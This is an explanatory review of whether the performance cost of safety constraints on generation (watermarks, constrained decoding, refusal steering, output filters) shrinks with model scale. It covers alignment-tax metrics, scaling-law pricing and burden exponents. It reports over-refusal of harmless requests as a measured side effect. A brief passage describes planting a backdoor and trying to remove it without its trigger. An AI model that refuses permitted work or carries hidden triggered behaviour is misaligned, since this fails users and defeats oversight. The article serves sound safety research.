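# Does the Performance Cost of Safety Constraints on Generation Shrink with Model Scale?

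## Four ways to constrain a model's output, and why scale might matter

A safety constraint on generation changes how a trained language model samples, computes or releases its output, without retraining the model. Companies use these constraints to make machine-written text recognisable later, limit answers to permitted words or formats, make a model refuse dangerous requests, and block harmful answers before users see them. A constrained model may answer less accurately, refuse harmless requests, or run more slowly and cost more to run.

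Experiments from 2021 and 2022 suggested that making a model safer reduces its performance less as the model grows. Those experiments tested a prompt and a training method, so the same may not hold for watermarks, guided decoding, refusal steering and output filters. Whether it does depends largely on where in text generation each measure acts.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For a token i with logit l_i, the probability is

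p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

so every token gets a positive share, and the shares add up to one.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the step with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

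Once the model has assigned a probability to each possible next token, the system has to choose one. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) tends to produce generic, repetitive text, so most systems sample a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this draw as a lookup. The program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token whose interval contains the number. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. Changing one token can therefore change everything that comes after it.

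Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every logit by the temperature, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between logits and a value above 1 narrows them. Entropy measures how spread out the resulting probabilities are, and its formula is H = −Σ p_i log p_i. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely words give an entropy of 2 bits, and a word that is certain gives an entropy of 0. *SSG* (2026), a paper on watermarking, uses this formula to define its hard cases.

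| Next word | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 44% | 59% | 95% |
| the | 0.9 | 33% | 32% | 5% |
| your | 0.1 | 15% | 7% | about 0% |
| that | −0.5 | 8% | 2% | about 0% |
| Entropy | | 1.75 bits | 1.34 bits | 0.28 bits |

Entropy also varies from step to step, even at a fixed temperature. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on one token, while at the start of a story, hundreds of tokens would be reasonable.

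### Where each measure acts

Watermarking hides a statistical signal in the text so that someone with the right key can later tell that a model wrote it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the green-list watermark, which changes the logits just before softmax. At each step, a function of a secret key and the preceding text splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the program adds a fixed amount, delta, to every green logit. The detector rebuilds the lists and tests whether the text contains more green tokens than expected by chance. If "your" and "that" are green and delta is 2, their combined probability rises from 23% to 69%. If the original logits were ten times as large, which would give the probabilities in the last column of the table, the same delta would leave "all" at 95%. The watermark therefore has a large effect when many words would fit,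 which nearly disappears when only one would. Distortion-free watermarks leave the output distribution unchanged on average over secret keys.

Guided decoding also works on the logits or the probabilities, but it does so to control what the text contains. In its hard form, called constrained decoding, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If a rule forbids "all" in the example, "the" goes from 33% to 59%. Constrained decoding is commonly used to enforce a grammar. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), for example, describes restricting the vocabulary to tokens that keep the output valid under a data format such as JSON. Softer forms reweight the probabilities with a score for safety or quality. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) falls somewhere between the hard and soft forms,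 since it estimates a safety value for each candidate token and samples only from those above a threshold the user sets.

Refusal steering acts earlier, on the activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each of the model's many layers produces between input and logits. Activation steering adds a vector to these numbers during generation, and in refusal steering the vector points in a direction associated with declining a request. The vector can be the same for every input, or its strength can vary with the input, as in some of the methods that *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews. Because all the logits depend on the activations, adding the vector changes every logit at each step where the operator applies it. It can also disturb other things the model computes from the same activations.

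Output filters, which act last, are classifiers that read the generated text or the model's activations and can stop the response. Many are themselves language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build one, by prompting a general model with safety principles or by fine-tuning a model on labelled safety data, as with the Llama Guard series. A filter that can only block responses doesn't change the wording of the answers it approves, but it can withhold an answer that was fine.

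Safety training, unlike a watermark or a filter, changes the model's weights, the numbers that the network learns. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests, and preference alignment teaches it to produce the answers that people marked as better or less harmful. That last stage changes the model's behavior everywhere, whereas an operator can switch off a watermark or a filter and have the old model back. Some methods fall between the two. *SafeRI* (2026), for instance, keeps the main network frozen but switches on a small set of trained safety weights whenever the text being written starts to look risky.

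### What a constraint can cost, and what counts as scale

The most studied drawback of constraining a model's output is worse answers, such as lower test accuracy, code that fails or clumsier prose. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* explains that any intervention changes what the model would have written, and the safety score guiding the change doesn't measure helpfulness, coherence or style. Much of the damage is also unnecessary, because some interventions change answers that would have been safe anyway.

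Constraints can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a Linux server. Filters and refusal steering are the most likely causes, and an accuracy test that uses only school mathematics won't detect these refusals.

The remaining drawback is extra computation, which delays responses and costs operators money. Adding delta to some logits takes little computation compared with running the network, while a filter that is itself a language model has to process all the text. *CARE* (2025) describes a computationally heavy method. When the system detects unsafe text, it rolls back, has the model write a short criticism of what it had produced, and generates the passage again with that criticism in context. If a request never triggers the detector, the only added computation is the detection.

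Researchers call the performance or resources given up for safety the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax, and a negative tax is a gain. They disagree about whether the tax is inevitable. Wang and colleagues define it as something that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" impose, and trace the trade-off to image classifiers that lost accuracy when researchers trained them to resist adversarial noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, treats the tax as a family of trade-offs that appear under particular training and testing procedures, and argues against assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The evidence below fits the second view better. The size of the tax also matters in practice because developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its tax is low, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes.

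Here, "scale" means parameter count (the number of weights in the model) unless otherwise specified. Elsewhere it can also mean the computation spent on training, or measured capability. Canale (2026) points out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that parameter count alone is an ambiguous guide to capability, because the best use of a training budget increases the amount of training text along with the number of parameters. Two 7-billion-parameter models from different years can differ enormously in capability, so an apparent size trend across several model families may really be a trend in training data or age. Trends within one family avoid that problem but tend to cover few sizes. Most of the comparisons Canale gathers, on many kinds of safety properties, rest on two to five sizes, so one odd model can create or hide a trend.

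### Where the expectation of a shrinking cost came from

The idea that large models lose little performance to safety constraints comes mainly from two papers by the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried one of the simplest safety measures, which was to place a prompt before each task. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They used seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before.

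To measure the tax, Askell and colleagues ran standard tests with and without the prompt. On two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. Their explanation is that the prompt confused the small models. This was the first paper to report a tax that vanished with scale, but the same models and prompt gave a different result on Lambada, which asks a model for the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered Lambada scores slightly, with no significant dependence on model size, though details of how the questions were formatted affected the scores far more than the prompt did. The researchers added that more intensive interventions might well reduce performance.

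The following year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) moved from prompting to training. People compared pairs of answers, a second model, called a preference model, learned to predict their choices, and the language model was then trained to produce answers that the preference model scored highly. This training lowered small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge and language. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Programming results followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues wrote of "alignment bonuses", and said the answer to whether alignment training compromises large models' abilities was an almost categorical no.

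Around the same time, OpenAI reported that human-feedback training had made its InstructGPT models worse on some public language tests, and that mixing ordinary pretraining into the process greatly reduced the decline. Such a decline could evidently shrink because of a better training method as well as a bigger model.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the bonus. Bai and colleagues call the programming gains modest and report that prompting the code model without safety training did slightly better. The multiple-choice format they used tends to help large models and hurt small ones, with or without safety training. They also collected the human feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training text resembled what the largest models would have written anyway. They raise this last point in a footnote, but later work makes it look more important.

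That later work concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples, and its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with one set of examples and to 32.5% with another. Every model they tested had 32 billion parameters, so the study cannot show a trend with size, but the large drop occurred at a size between the two at which Bai and colleagues had found a bonus.

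The follow-up studies suggest that the loss in performance depends more on the safety data than on model size. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning suffers more when the safety examples differ more from what the model itself would write, and that rewriting the examples in the model's own style recovers much of the loss. If so, part of the large models' advantage in 2022 may have come from which models produced the conversations used for feedback. A newer training method, *EOPSA* (2026), changed average reasoning scores by only 0.54 percentage points on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.34 on the 32-billion one. However, reasoning scores don't measure unnecessary refusals, and on the smaller model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 6.6%.

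### Why these results do not carry over to constraints on generation

Canale's October 2026 overview lists findings on how safety properties change with model size. The only evidence it lists that the alignment tax shrinks with scale is the two Anthropic papers. Neither paper tested a watermark, a decoding rule, a steering vector or a filter on answers.

The reasons for the decline seem specific to prompting and training, so it may not extend to other constraints. Larger models are better at inferring what a prompt means, which would explain why a long and somewhat irrelevant preamble stops hurting their performance. That ability doesn't help with a watermark, which contains nothing to interpret. For training, Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models fine-tune more effectively and are less prone to lose old skills while learning new ones. A measure that leaves the weights unchanged cannot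 cause forgetting, so a large model's resistance to forgetting gives it no advantage there. The improvement in test scores is even less likely to carry over. Both the prompt and the feedback training gave the model information about how to be a good assistant, and some of that information helped on tests, but a watermark's secret list of green tokens contains nothing that would help a model write a working Python function.

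Bai and colleagues do report two side results that are more relevant. One concerns preference models, which can also serve as filters or guide decoding. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This result is about the size of the preference model, and a company can pair a large preference model with a small generating model or the reverse.

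The other side result concerns detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. Detection was scored by AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It improved with model size, and the best result without any harmful examples was about 0.85, from the 52-billion-parameter model. Ten harmful examples brought the 13-million-parameter model to 0.86, roughly matching the score that a model four thousand times larger reached without any. The same number of examples raised the largest model to 0.94. The detector classified requests rather than answers, so this is only indirect evidence about output filters.

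There are reasons to expect scale to matter for the constraints themselves, but they suggest different effects. A green-list watermark needs steps at which several tokens have similar logits. If larger models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, the watermark will do less harm to the text but also leave a weaker signal for the detector. Reinforcement learning also tends to lower a model's entropy, as Bai and colleagues observed, so a size trend in raw models may not hold in the assistants that people use. Forbidding a token does most damage when the model has no good second choice, and a more capable model may have one more often. The effect of scale on steering depends on whether a larger network keeps refusal more separate from the other things it computes, which is hard to guess without measuring. A filter of fixed size accounts for a smaller share of the total computation when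 the model is larger, but there is no similar reason for the share of harmless answers it blocks to fall.

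## How the choice of measure can reverse the trend

Whether a safety constraint causes a smaller performance loss in a larger model depends on how researchers measure the loss. They can compare test scores, errors or computation, and they can use the same constraint setting for every model or tune it for each one. A single experiment can show the loss shrinking with model size under one of these choices and growing under another.

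### Points, proportions and errors

Suppose a constraint lowers a small model's accuracy on a test from 40% to 36%, and a large model's from 95% to 92%.

| Measure of cost | Small model | Large model | As size grows, the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 4 | 3 | falls |
| Share of baseline accuracy lost | 10% | 3% | falls |
| Relative rise in errors | 7% | 60% | rises |

Percentage points measure the extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Dividing by the baseline makes tests of different difficulty easier to compare, but it makes the large model look better, because the same drop is a smaller share of a higher score. The rise in errors matters most to someone who relies on the answers and has to catch the mistakes, since the large model now gets eight questions per hundred wrong instead of five.

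The same problem comes up in public health. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) explain in *Measuring health disparities* that when a disease becomes rarer in two groups, the absolute and relative gaps between them can move in opposite directions. The same can happen with constrained and unconstrained models, because both make fewer errors as they grow.

A loss of ability can also look smaller when scores are near their ceiling. If accuracy is an S-shaped (logistic) function of underlying ability, and the constraint lowers every model's ability by half a unit, a model that scored 50% drops to 38%, one that scored 95% drops to 92%, and one that scored 99% drops only to 98.4%. Measured in percentage points, the same loss of ability seems to shrink with scale. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology, in which equal effects on the strength of a memory produce unequal effects on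 the rate of recall. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that a difference between groups can disappear when researchers switch from probabilities to an unbounded scale such as log-odds. In log-odds, the losses in the table are 0.17 for the small model and 0.50 for the large one.

An easy test therefore partly measures how far the large model's ability exceeds what the task requires. A very hard test can instead make the performance loss appear to grow with scale, because a small model that is already guessing on four-choice questions scores about 25% with or without the constraint.

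Dividing by something that grows with the model is even riskier. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares models' scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, with their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common falsehoods. Across the sizes of the Pythia family, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989, so models that did better on one did worse on the other. After dividing both scores by model width (the length of the list of activations at each layer), the correlation was +0.963. The sign flipped in all five families tested. But width grows much faster than test scores, so dividing by it makes both numbers fall together whatever the scores were. The paper warns that a shared, growing denominator can create a false positive correlation, and it backs its conclusion with a separate experiment that doesn't use the ratio.

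### Pricing a loss in computation

Another approach measures the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. Alignment researcher Jan Leike's blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* does this for the computation used when the model is run. If a safer model needs T% more computation per task to match the original, the tax is T%. The extra computation can go toward generating several answers and keeping the best. If the model always needs two answers instead of one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the three extra answers would make it 30%. This measure translates directly into money, but it works only where extra attempts help and there is a way to identify the best one.

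The alternative is to price the loss in training, using a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Loss here is the average of −log p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

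L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N, the number of parameters, is the loss due to limited size, and the term with D, the number of training tokens, is the loss due to limited training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper worsened the fit. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478.

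Now suppose a safety constraint adds 0.01 to the loss of every model, whatever its size, while the amount of training data stays fixed. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the calculation goes as follows:

1. N^α is (10^9)^0.3478, or about 1,350, so the loss due to limited size is 482.01 / 1,350 = 0.357.
2. The constraint raises this to 0.367.
3. An unconstrained model with a size term of 0.367 would have (0.357 / 0.367)^(1/0.3478) = 0.92 times as many parameters.

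The constrained model therefore performs like an ordinary model about 8% smaller. E and the data term cancel because they are the same on both sides. To recover the lost performance, the developer needs a model whose size term is 0.01 lower than the original's, which takes about 9% more parameters. At larger sizes, the same 0.01 reduction requires a very different increase in parameters.

| | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
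|---|---|---|---|
| Loss due to limited size | 0.357 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| The same, with the constraint | 0.367 | 0.170 | 0.082 |
| Size of an unconstrained model with equal loss | 0.92 billion | 8.4 billion | 69 billion |
| Share of parameters lost | 8% | 16% | 31% |
| Extra parameters needed to win the loss back | 9% | 20% | 54% |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with D fixed, 54% more parameters also means 54% more training compute. The percentage increase in compute needed to offset a fixed loss penalty grows with model size because of diminishing returns. Doubling a 1-billion-parameter model lowers its loss by 0.077, so a penalty of 0.01 cancels about an eighth of that gain. Doubling a 100-billion-parameter model lowers its loss by only 0.015, so the same penalty cancels about two thirds.

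For the share of parameters lost to stay at 8%, the penalty in loss would have to fall from 0.01 at 1 billion parameters to 0.002 at 100 billion. If the penalty fell only to 0.005, it would have halved, but the share would have risen from 8% to 18%.

Compressed models are a real example of a penalty that stays constant with scale. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with weights stored in fewer bits than usual and found that each level of compression multiplied the effective number of parameters by a constant. With 4-bit weights the multiplier was 0.923, so a model of any size behaved as if it had lost 7.7% of its parameters. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, that reduction would raise the loss by 0.010 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.002 at 100 billion. Someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that compression barely affects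 large models.

Researchers have also used this method to measure the performance lost by changing a finished model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an approximate reconstruction, made by a tool for finding interpretable features. The resulting loss was about what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The researchers prefer this figure to the usual score, which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether, because deletion does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

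The 31% in the example is less certain than the 8% because it extrapolates to 100 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues fitted models of only up to about 16 billion. Their unrounded constants also give 8% and 31%, because the two fits differ mainly in E and the data term, but this agreement doesn't test the formula itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the models used to fit it well but predicts larger ones less well, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. A rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) usually extrapolates better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the 2022 paper's advice on how to balance parameters against data, which is a separate question from predicting the loss of a huge model. The direction of the result is more certain than its size,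 since it requires only that each doubling of model size lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling.

The penalty of 0.01 is invented, and a real constraint may well raise loss less in a larger model. Loss also does not measure some of the ways constraints hurt performance, such as causing refusals of harmless requests.

### The same setting or the same safety

Researchers who compare model sizes also have to decide what to hold constant. At fixed strength, every model gets the same setting, such as the same delta for a watermark or the same multiple of a steering vector. At fixed effect, they tune the setting for each model until all reach the same safety result, then compare costs.

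Suppose a steering vector at strength 1 makes a small model refuse 95% of harmful requests and lowers its accuracy by 5 points. At the same strength, a large model refuses only 70% and loses 2 points. The accuracy loss is less than half as large, but the large model also refuses fewer harmful requests. If it needs strength 2 to refuse 95%, and then loses 6 points, the loss at equal safety is larger for the large model. The fair comparison is at equal refusal rates, because a comparison at fixed strength shows only what happens when an operator switches to a larger model without changing the settings.

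*Lying Is Just a Phase* steered three Pythia models with a vector meant to make their answers more truthful, using the same coefficient for each. The vector changed the output on 60% of prompts at 410 million parameters, 30% at 1 billion and 20% at 2.8 billion. The paper takes this to mean that the larger models had fewer faults to correct. The same coefficient may also have steered them less strongly, and an experiment with only one strength can't separate the two explanations.

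Watermarking researchers have a well-developed version of the fixed-effect method. In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) searched for settings that gave each watermark the same detection rate, then measured text quality at those settings. They did this at detection rates of 70% and 95%, and the results differed so much that, without matching detection rates, one could make almost any method look better than another in some respect. *WaterSearch* (2025) also compares methods at a 95% detection rate. But all the models in both papers have about 7 billion parameters, so the papers compare watermarks but not model sizes.

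A substitute that takes less work is to divide the side effects by the safety gained, as *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) does for training that shifts a model's values. This works if side effects grow in proportion to the safety gained. If the last few points of safety add the most side effects, a lightly constrained model will show fewer side effects per point than a heavily constrained one, for reasons unrelated to its size.

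Comparing models at a fixed safety effect also depends on the test used to measure that effect. Canale notes that an unchanging attacker or judge may find a smaller share of a stronger model's failures. Two models that both test at 5% harmful answers might then have different true rates, and making the larger one safe would seem to reduce its performance less than it really does.

### Canale's burden exponents

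Canale turns the fixed-effect comparison into a formula:

B(N) = a × N^α

B is the burden, the effort a given safety method needs to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target. This α is unrelated to the one in the loss formula. Burden can be the number of distinct failures that a standard search finds on a fixed budget, all of which then need correcting, the training data or compute needed to push the failure rate below the target, or the capability lost once the model gets there. Canale suggests converting lost capability into training compute, as in the example above, and this version best fits constraints on generation.

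The exponent measures how fast the burden grows. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. With an exponent of 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort, so safety takes a smaller share of the budget. An exponent of 1 keeps the share constant. Above 1 the share rises, which Canale calls alignment debt. The constant loss penalty of 0.01 would fall in this group, because the extra parameters needed to offset it grow from about 85 million for a 1-billion-parameter model to 54 billion for a 100-billion-parameter one, an average exponent of 1.4.

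Canale has measured some exponents, all for training effort. One set comes from existing data on small Pythia models trained to classify text, for example as spam or not, and then to resist adversarial attacks. The burden was the compute needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10%. The others come from a pilot on Qwen2.5 models, in which small trained add-ons corrected false answers, risky stated dispositions (such as seeking power) or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The intervals below are wide because they allow for several analyses at once.

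| What was corrected | Sizes | Exponent, in compute | Interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to attacks (Pythia, spam) | 8, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | scaling helps |
| False answers (Qwen2.5) | 7, from 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions (Qwen2.5) | 7, from 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |
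| Sycophancy (Qwen2.5) | 7, from 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |

These results all measure how much training it takes to change a model, so they don't show whether watermarks, decoding rules, steering or filters reduce performance less as models grow. Even for training, the trend depends on the units. The Pythia exponent is −0.42 when training is counted in examples instead of compute, so larger models need fewer examples even though they need more compute in total. The target matters too, because large Qwen2.5 models give fewer false answers before any correction and so start closer to the goal of 10%. When Canale instead asked each model to halve its own initial rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 for the original target measured in the same simplified way, and the verdict became undetermined. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior, and then tried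 to remove it without knowing its trigger. The backdoor survived all the training at four of five model sizes, which left too few measurements to fit a line.

Extrapolating from small models can also underestimate the burden at larger scales. Suppose the burden is the sum of two parts, 10 × N^0.5 and N^1.2, with N in billions of parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the slow-growing part makes up ten elevenths of the total, and a power law fitted between 1 and 10 billion has an exponent of 0.64. Between 100 billion and 1 trillion, the fast-growing part dominates and the exponent is 1.09. Extending the first fit to 1 trillion would underestimate the burden almost fivefold. Canale proves that such extrapolation gives an underestimate whenever the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents. If some parts level off or vanish in large models, it can instead give an overestimate.

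The Qwen2.5 data give some support to the worry. For false answers, the exponent is −0.05 over all sizes, 0.18 from 3 billion parameters up and 0.63 from 7 billion up. For risky dispositions, the exponent rises from 0.48 to 0.71 and then falls to 0.59, with wide intervals. Among the largest models, safety may only be keeping pace with size.

### Other ways to get a false trend

Trends that span several model families can reflect differences in training. *Lying Is Just a Phase* measures how closely a model's internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness align. The score was 0.025 for Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 for Qwen3 at 1.7 billion, even though both models come from the same developer. Canale notes that even within Qwen2.5, the sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings.

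An exponent estimated from only a few model sizes is more uncertain than most readers would guess. By Canale's formula, five sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range can determine the exponent to within ±0.1 if the cost at each size is accurate to about 11%. For three sizes, the same formula gives a margin of ±0.43, which is often too wide to tell a shrinking share from a growing one. Two sizes are too few to estimate the scatter around the line.

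Many trends also come without error bars. In Canale's pilot, the first training run on sycophancy at 72 billion parameters suggested a steep rise in the burden. Two more runs with different random seeds showed no such rise, and the exponent fitted to models with at least 7 billion parameters fell from 1.22 to 0.93. Small numbers of test questions also add noise. Most WaterBench tasks have 200 questions. With that many, the drop from 95% to 92% in the first example is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.5 points if the two sets of answers are independent.

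Developers of closed commercial models usually don't publish parameter counts, so the size of those models can only be guessed from price or speed. Open models are also getting harder to compare by size, because many recent ones are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total and active parameter counts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

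## Watermarks: loss of quality at a fixed strength

A 2023 test of the green-list watermark gave the first clear evidence that a constraint on generation harms larger models less. The test covered three model sizes and used a mark so weak that a detector would usually miss it. Later experiments with stronger marks, other watermarks and measures of safety don't show a consistent trend.

### How the two basic watermarks choose a word

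The green-list watermark adds delta to the logits of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, called the green list, before the program picks each token. A hash function turns a secret key and the last few tokens of the text into a random-looking number. The number of tokens it reads is the window. The hash function's output seeds a random number generator, which assigns a fixed share of the vocabulary, often a quarter or a half, to the green list and the rest to the red list.

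The detector rebuilds these lists and counts the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 green tokens is almost five standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance.

Adding delta multiplies the odds of a green token against any red one by e^delta, which is 2.7 for a delta of 1, 7.4 for 2 and 148 for 5. Under greedy decoding with a delta of 1, a green token replaces a red favourite only if it has at least 37% of the favourite's probability, so a favourite with a probability above 73% is always chosen. If larger models exceed that threshold more often, the same delta will change fewer of their words.

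The Gumbel watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. The hash supplies a secret number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Here is one such draw for the four-word vocabulary used earlier, with invented secret numbers:

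| Next word | Probability p | Secret number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 44% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| the | 33% | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| your | 15% | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| that | 8% | 0.50 | about 0 |

The program picks "your". With another key it might have picked "all". *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) proves that, over all possible keys, the program picks each word with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the watermark is distortion-free. The detector recomputes the secret numbers and adds up −ln(1 − r) for the tokens in the text. Ordinary text averages 1 per token, and marked text scores higher because the program favoured tokens with a high r. One drawback is that the same prompt always produces the same answer under a given key.

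### Where a watermark can spoil an answer

The hash ignores meaning, so the green-list watermark is as likely to favour a wrong word as a right one. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, distinguish two ways this can cause a factual error. Suppose a passage gives the date of a meeting as May 12. The watermark may directly favour "21" over "12". It may also cause the error indirectly, by making the model write "session" instead of "meeting" earlier in the sentence. Both words are fine, but the change can reduce the attention, or weight, that the model gives the date in the passage when it computes the next token.

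They tested this with 1,000 questions whose answers were in a passage given to the model. When they switched the watermark off for factual tokens only, attention to the relevant part of the passage still fell as the watermark on the preceding text grew stronger. Marking the factual tokens themselves did more damage overall. At a setting that caught 90% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of others, the green-list watermark lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 12.9 percentage points, and leaving factual tokens unmarked cut the loss to 2.4 points. The errors that remained became more common later in an answer, and after about 70 tokens they made up most of the errors the watermark caused.

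A large model's high confidence in the date protects it against the direct route, but it's less clear that size helps against the gradual one. At the same detection rate, the total loss was 14.4 points for Mistral 7B, 12.9 for Llama 8B and 13.7 for Qwen2.5 14B. These losses show no trend with size, but only a strong trend would be detectable with three models from three families, the largest only twice the size of the smallest.

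The Gumbel watermark wouldn't lower average quality if every draw used fresh secret numbers. In practice the numbers come from the last few tokens, so they repeat whenever those tokens recur, and Fernandez and colleagues found that models repeated themselves more when the numbers depended on fewer tokens. Watermarks can lower coding scores substantially. *MARKMYWORDS* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 3 8B on coding problems at a temperature of 1. The model passed 17.5% of the tests without a watermark, 11.5% with a Gumbel watermark and 11% with a green-list one. Only distortion-free schemes that took their secret numbers from a long preset sequence matched the unmarked score, and the most efficient of those left a detectable mark in only 28% of programs.

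### The first sign of a trend

Fernandez and colleagues ran three sizes of Meta's LLaMA on six benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA test mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and Natural Questions and TriviaQA test recall of facts. For the green-list watermark, they used greedy decoding and a delta of 1. The first five rows of the table are for a window of one token, and the last two combine windows of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 tokens.

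| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without a watermark | 20.45 | 25.25 | 32.56 |
| Average score with the green-list watermark | 19.09 | 24.02 | 32.20 |
| Points lost | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.36 |
| Share of the baseline lost | 6.7% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Relative rise in errors | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Points lost, average of six windows | 1.27 | 1.56 | 0.65 |
| Points lost, range over six windows | 0.74 to 1.80 | 1.15 to 2.14 | −0.20 to 1.65 |

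With the one-token window, the loss shrinks as models get larger, whether measured in points, as a share of the baseline or in errors. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that larger models predict better overall and are therefore more robust to small disturbances. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports the same trend and explanation in almost the same words, so it doesn't count as independent support.

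The paper gives no error bars, but the repeated runs with different windows show roughly how noisy the averages are. Over six windows, the 13-billion-parameter model lost slightly more points than the 7-billion one, and both lost 6.2% of their baseline. The 30-billion model lost 2.0%. The apparent steady decline is therefore a difference between the largest model and the other two, and even there the ranges overlap.

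The trend looks even weaker on individual benchmarks. With the one-token window, the losses from the smallest model to the largest were 2.2, 3.1 and 2.0 points on Natural Questions, and 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0 on TriviaQA. The 30-billion-parameter model's average is good partly because it scored slightly higher with the watermark on GSM8K, MathQA and HumanEval. These gains are probably due to chance. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 problems, so one extra solution adds 0.6 points.

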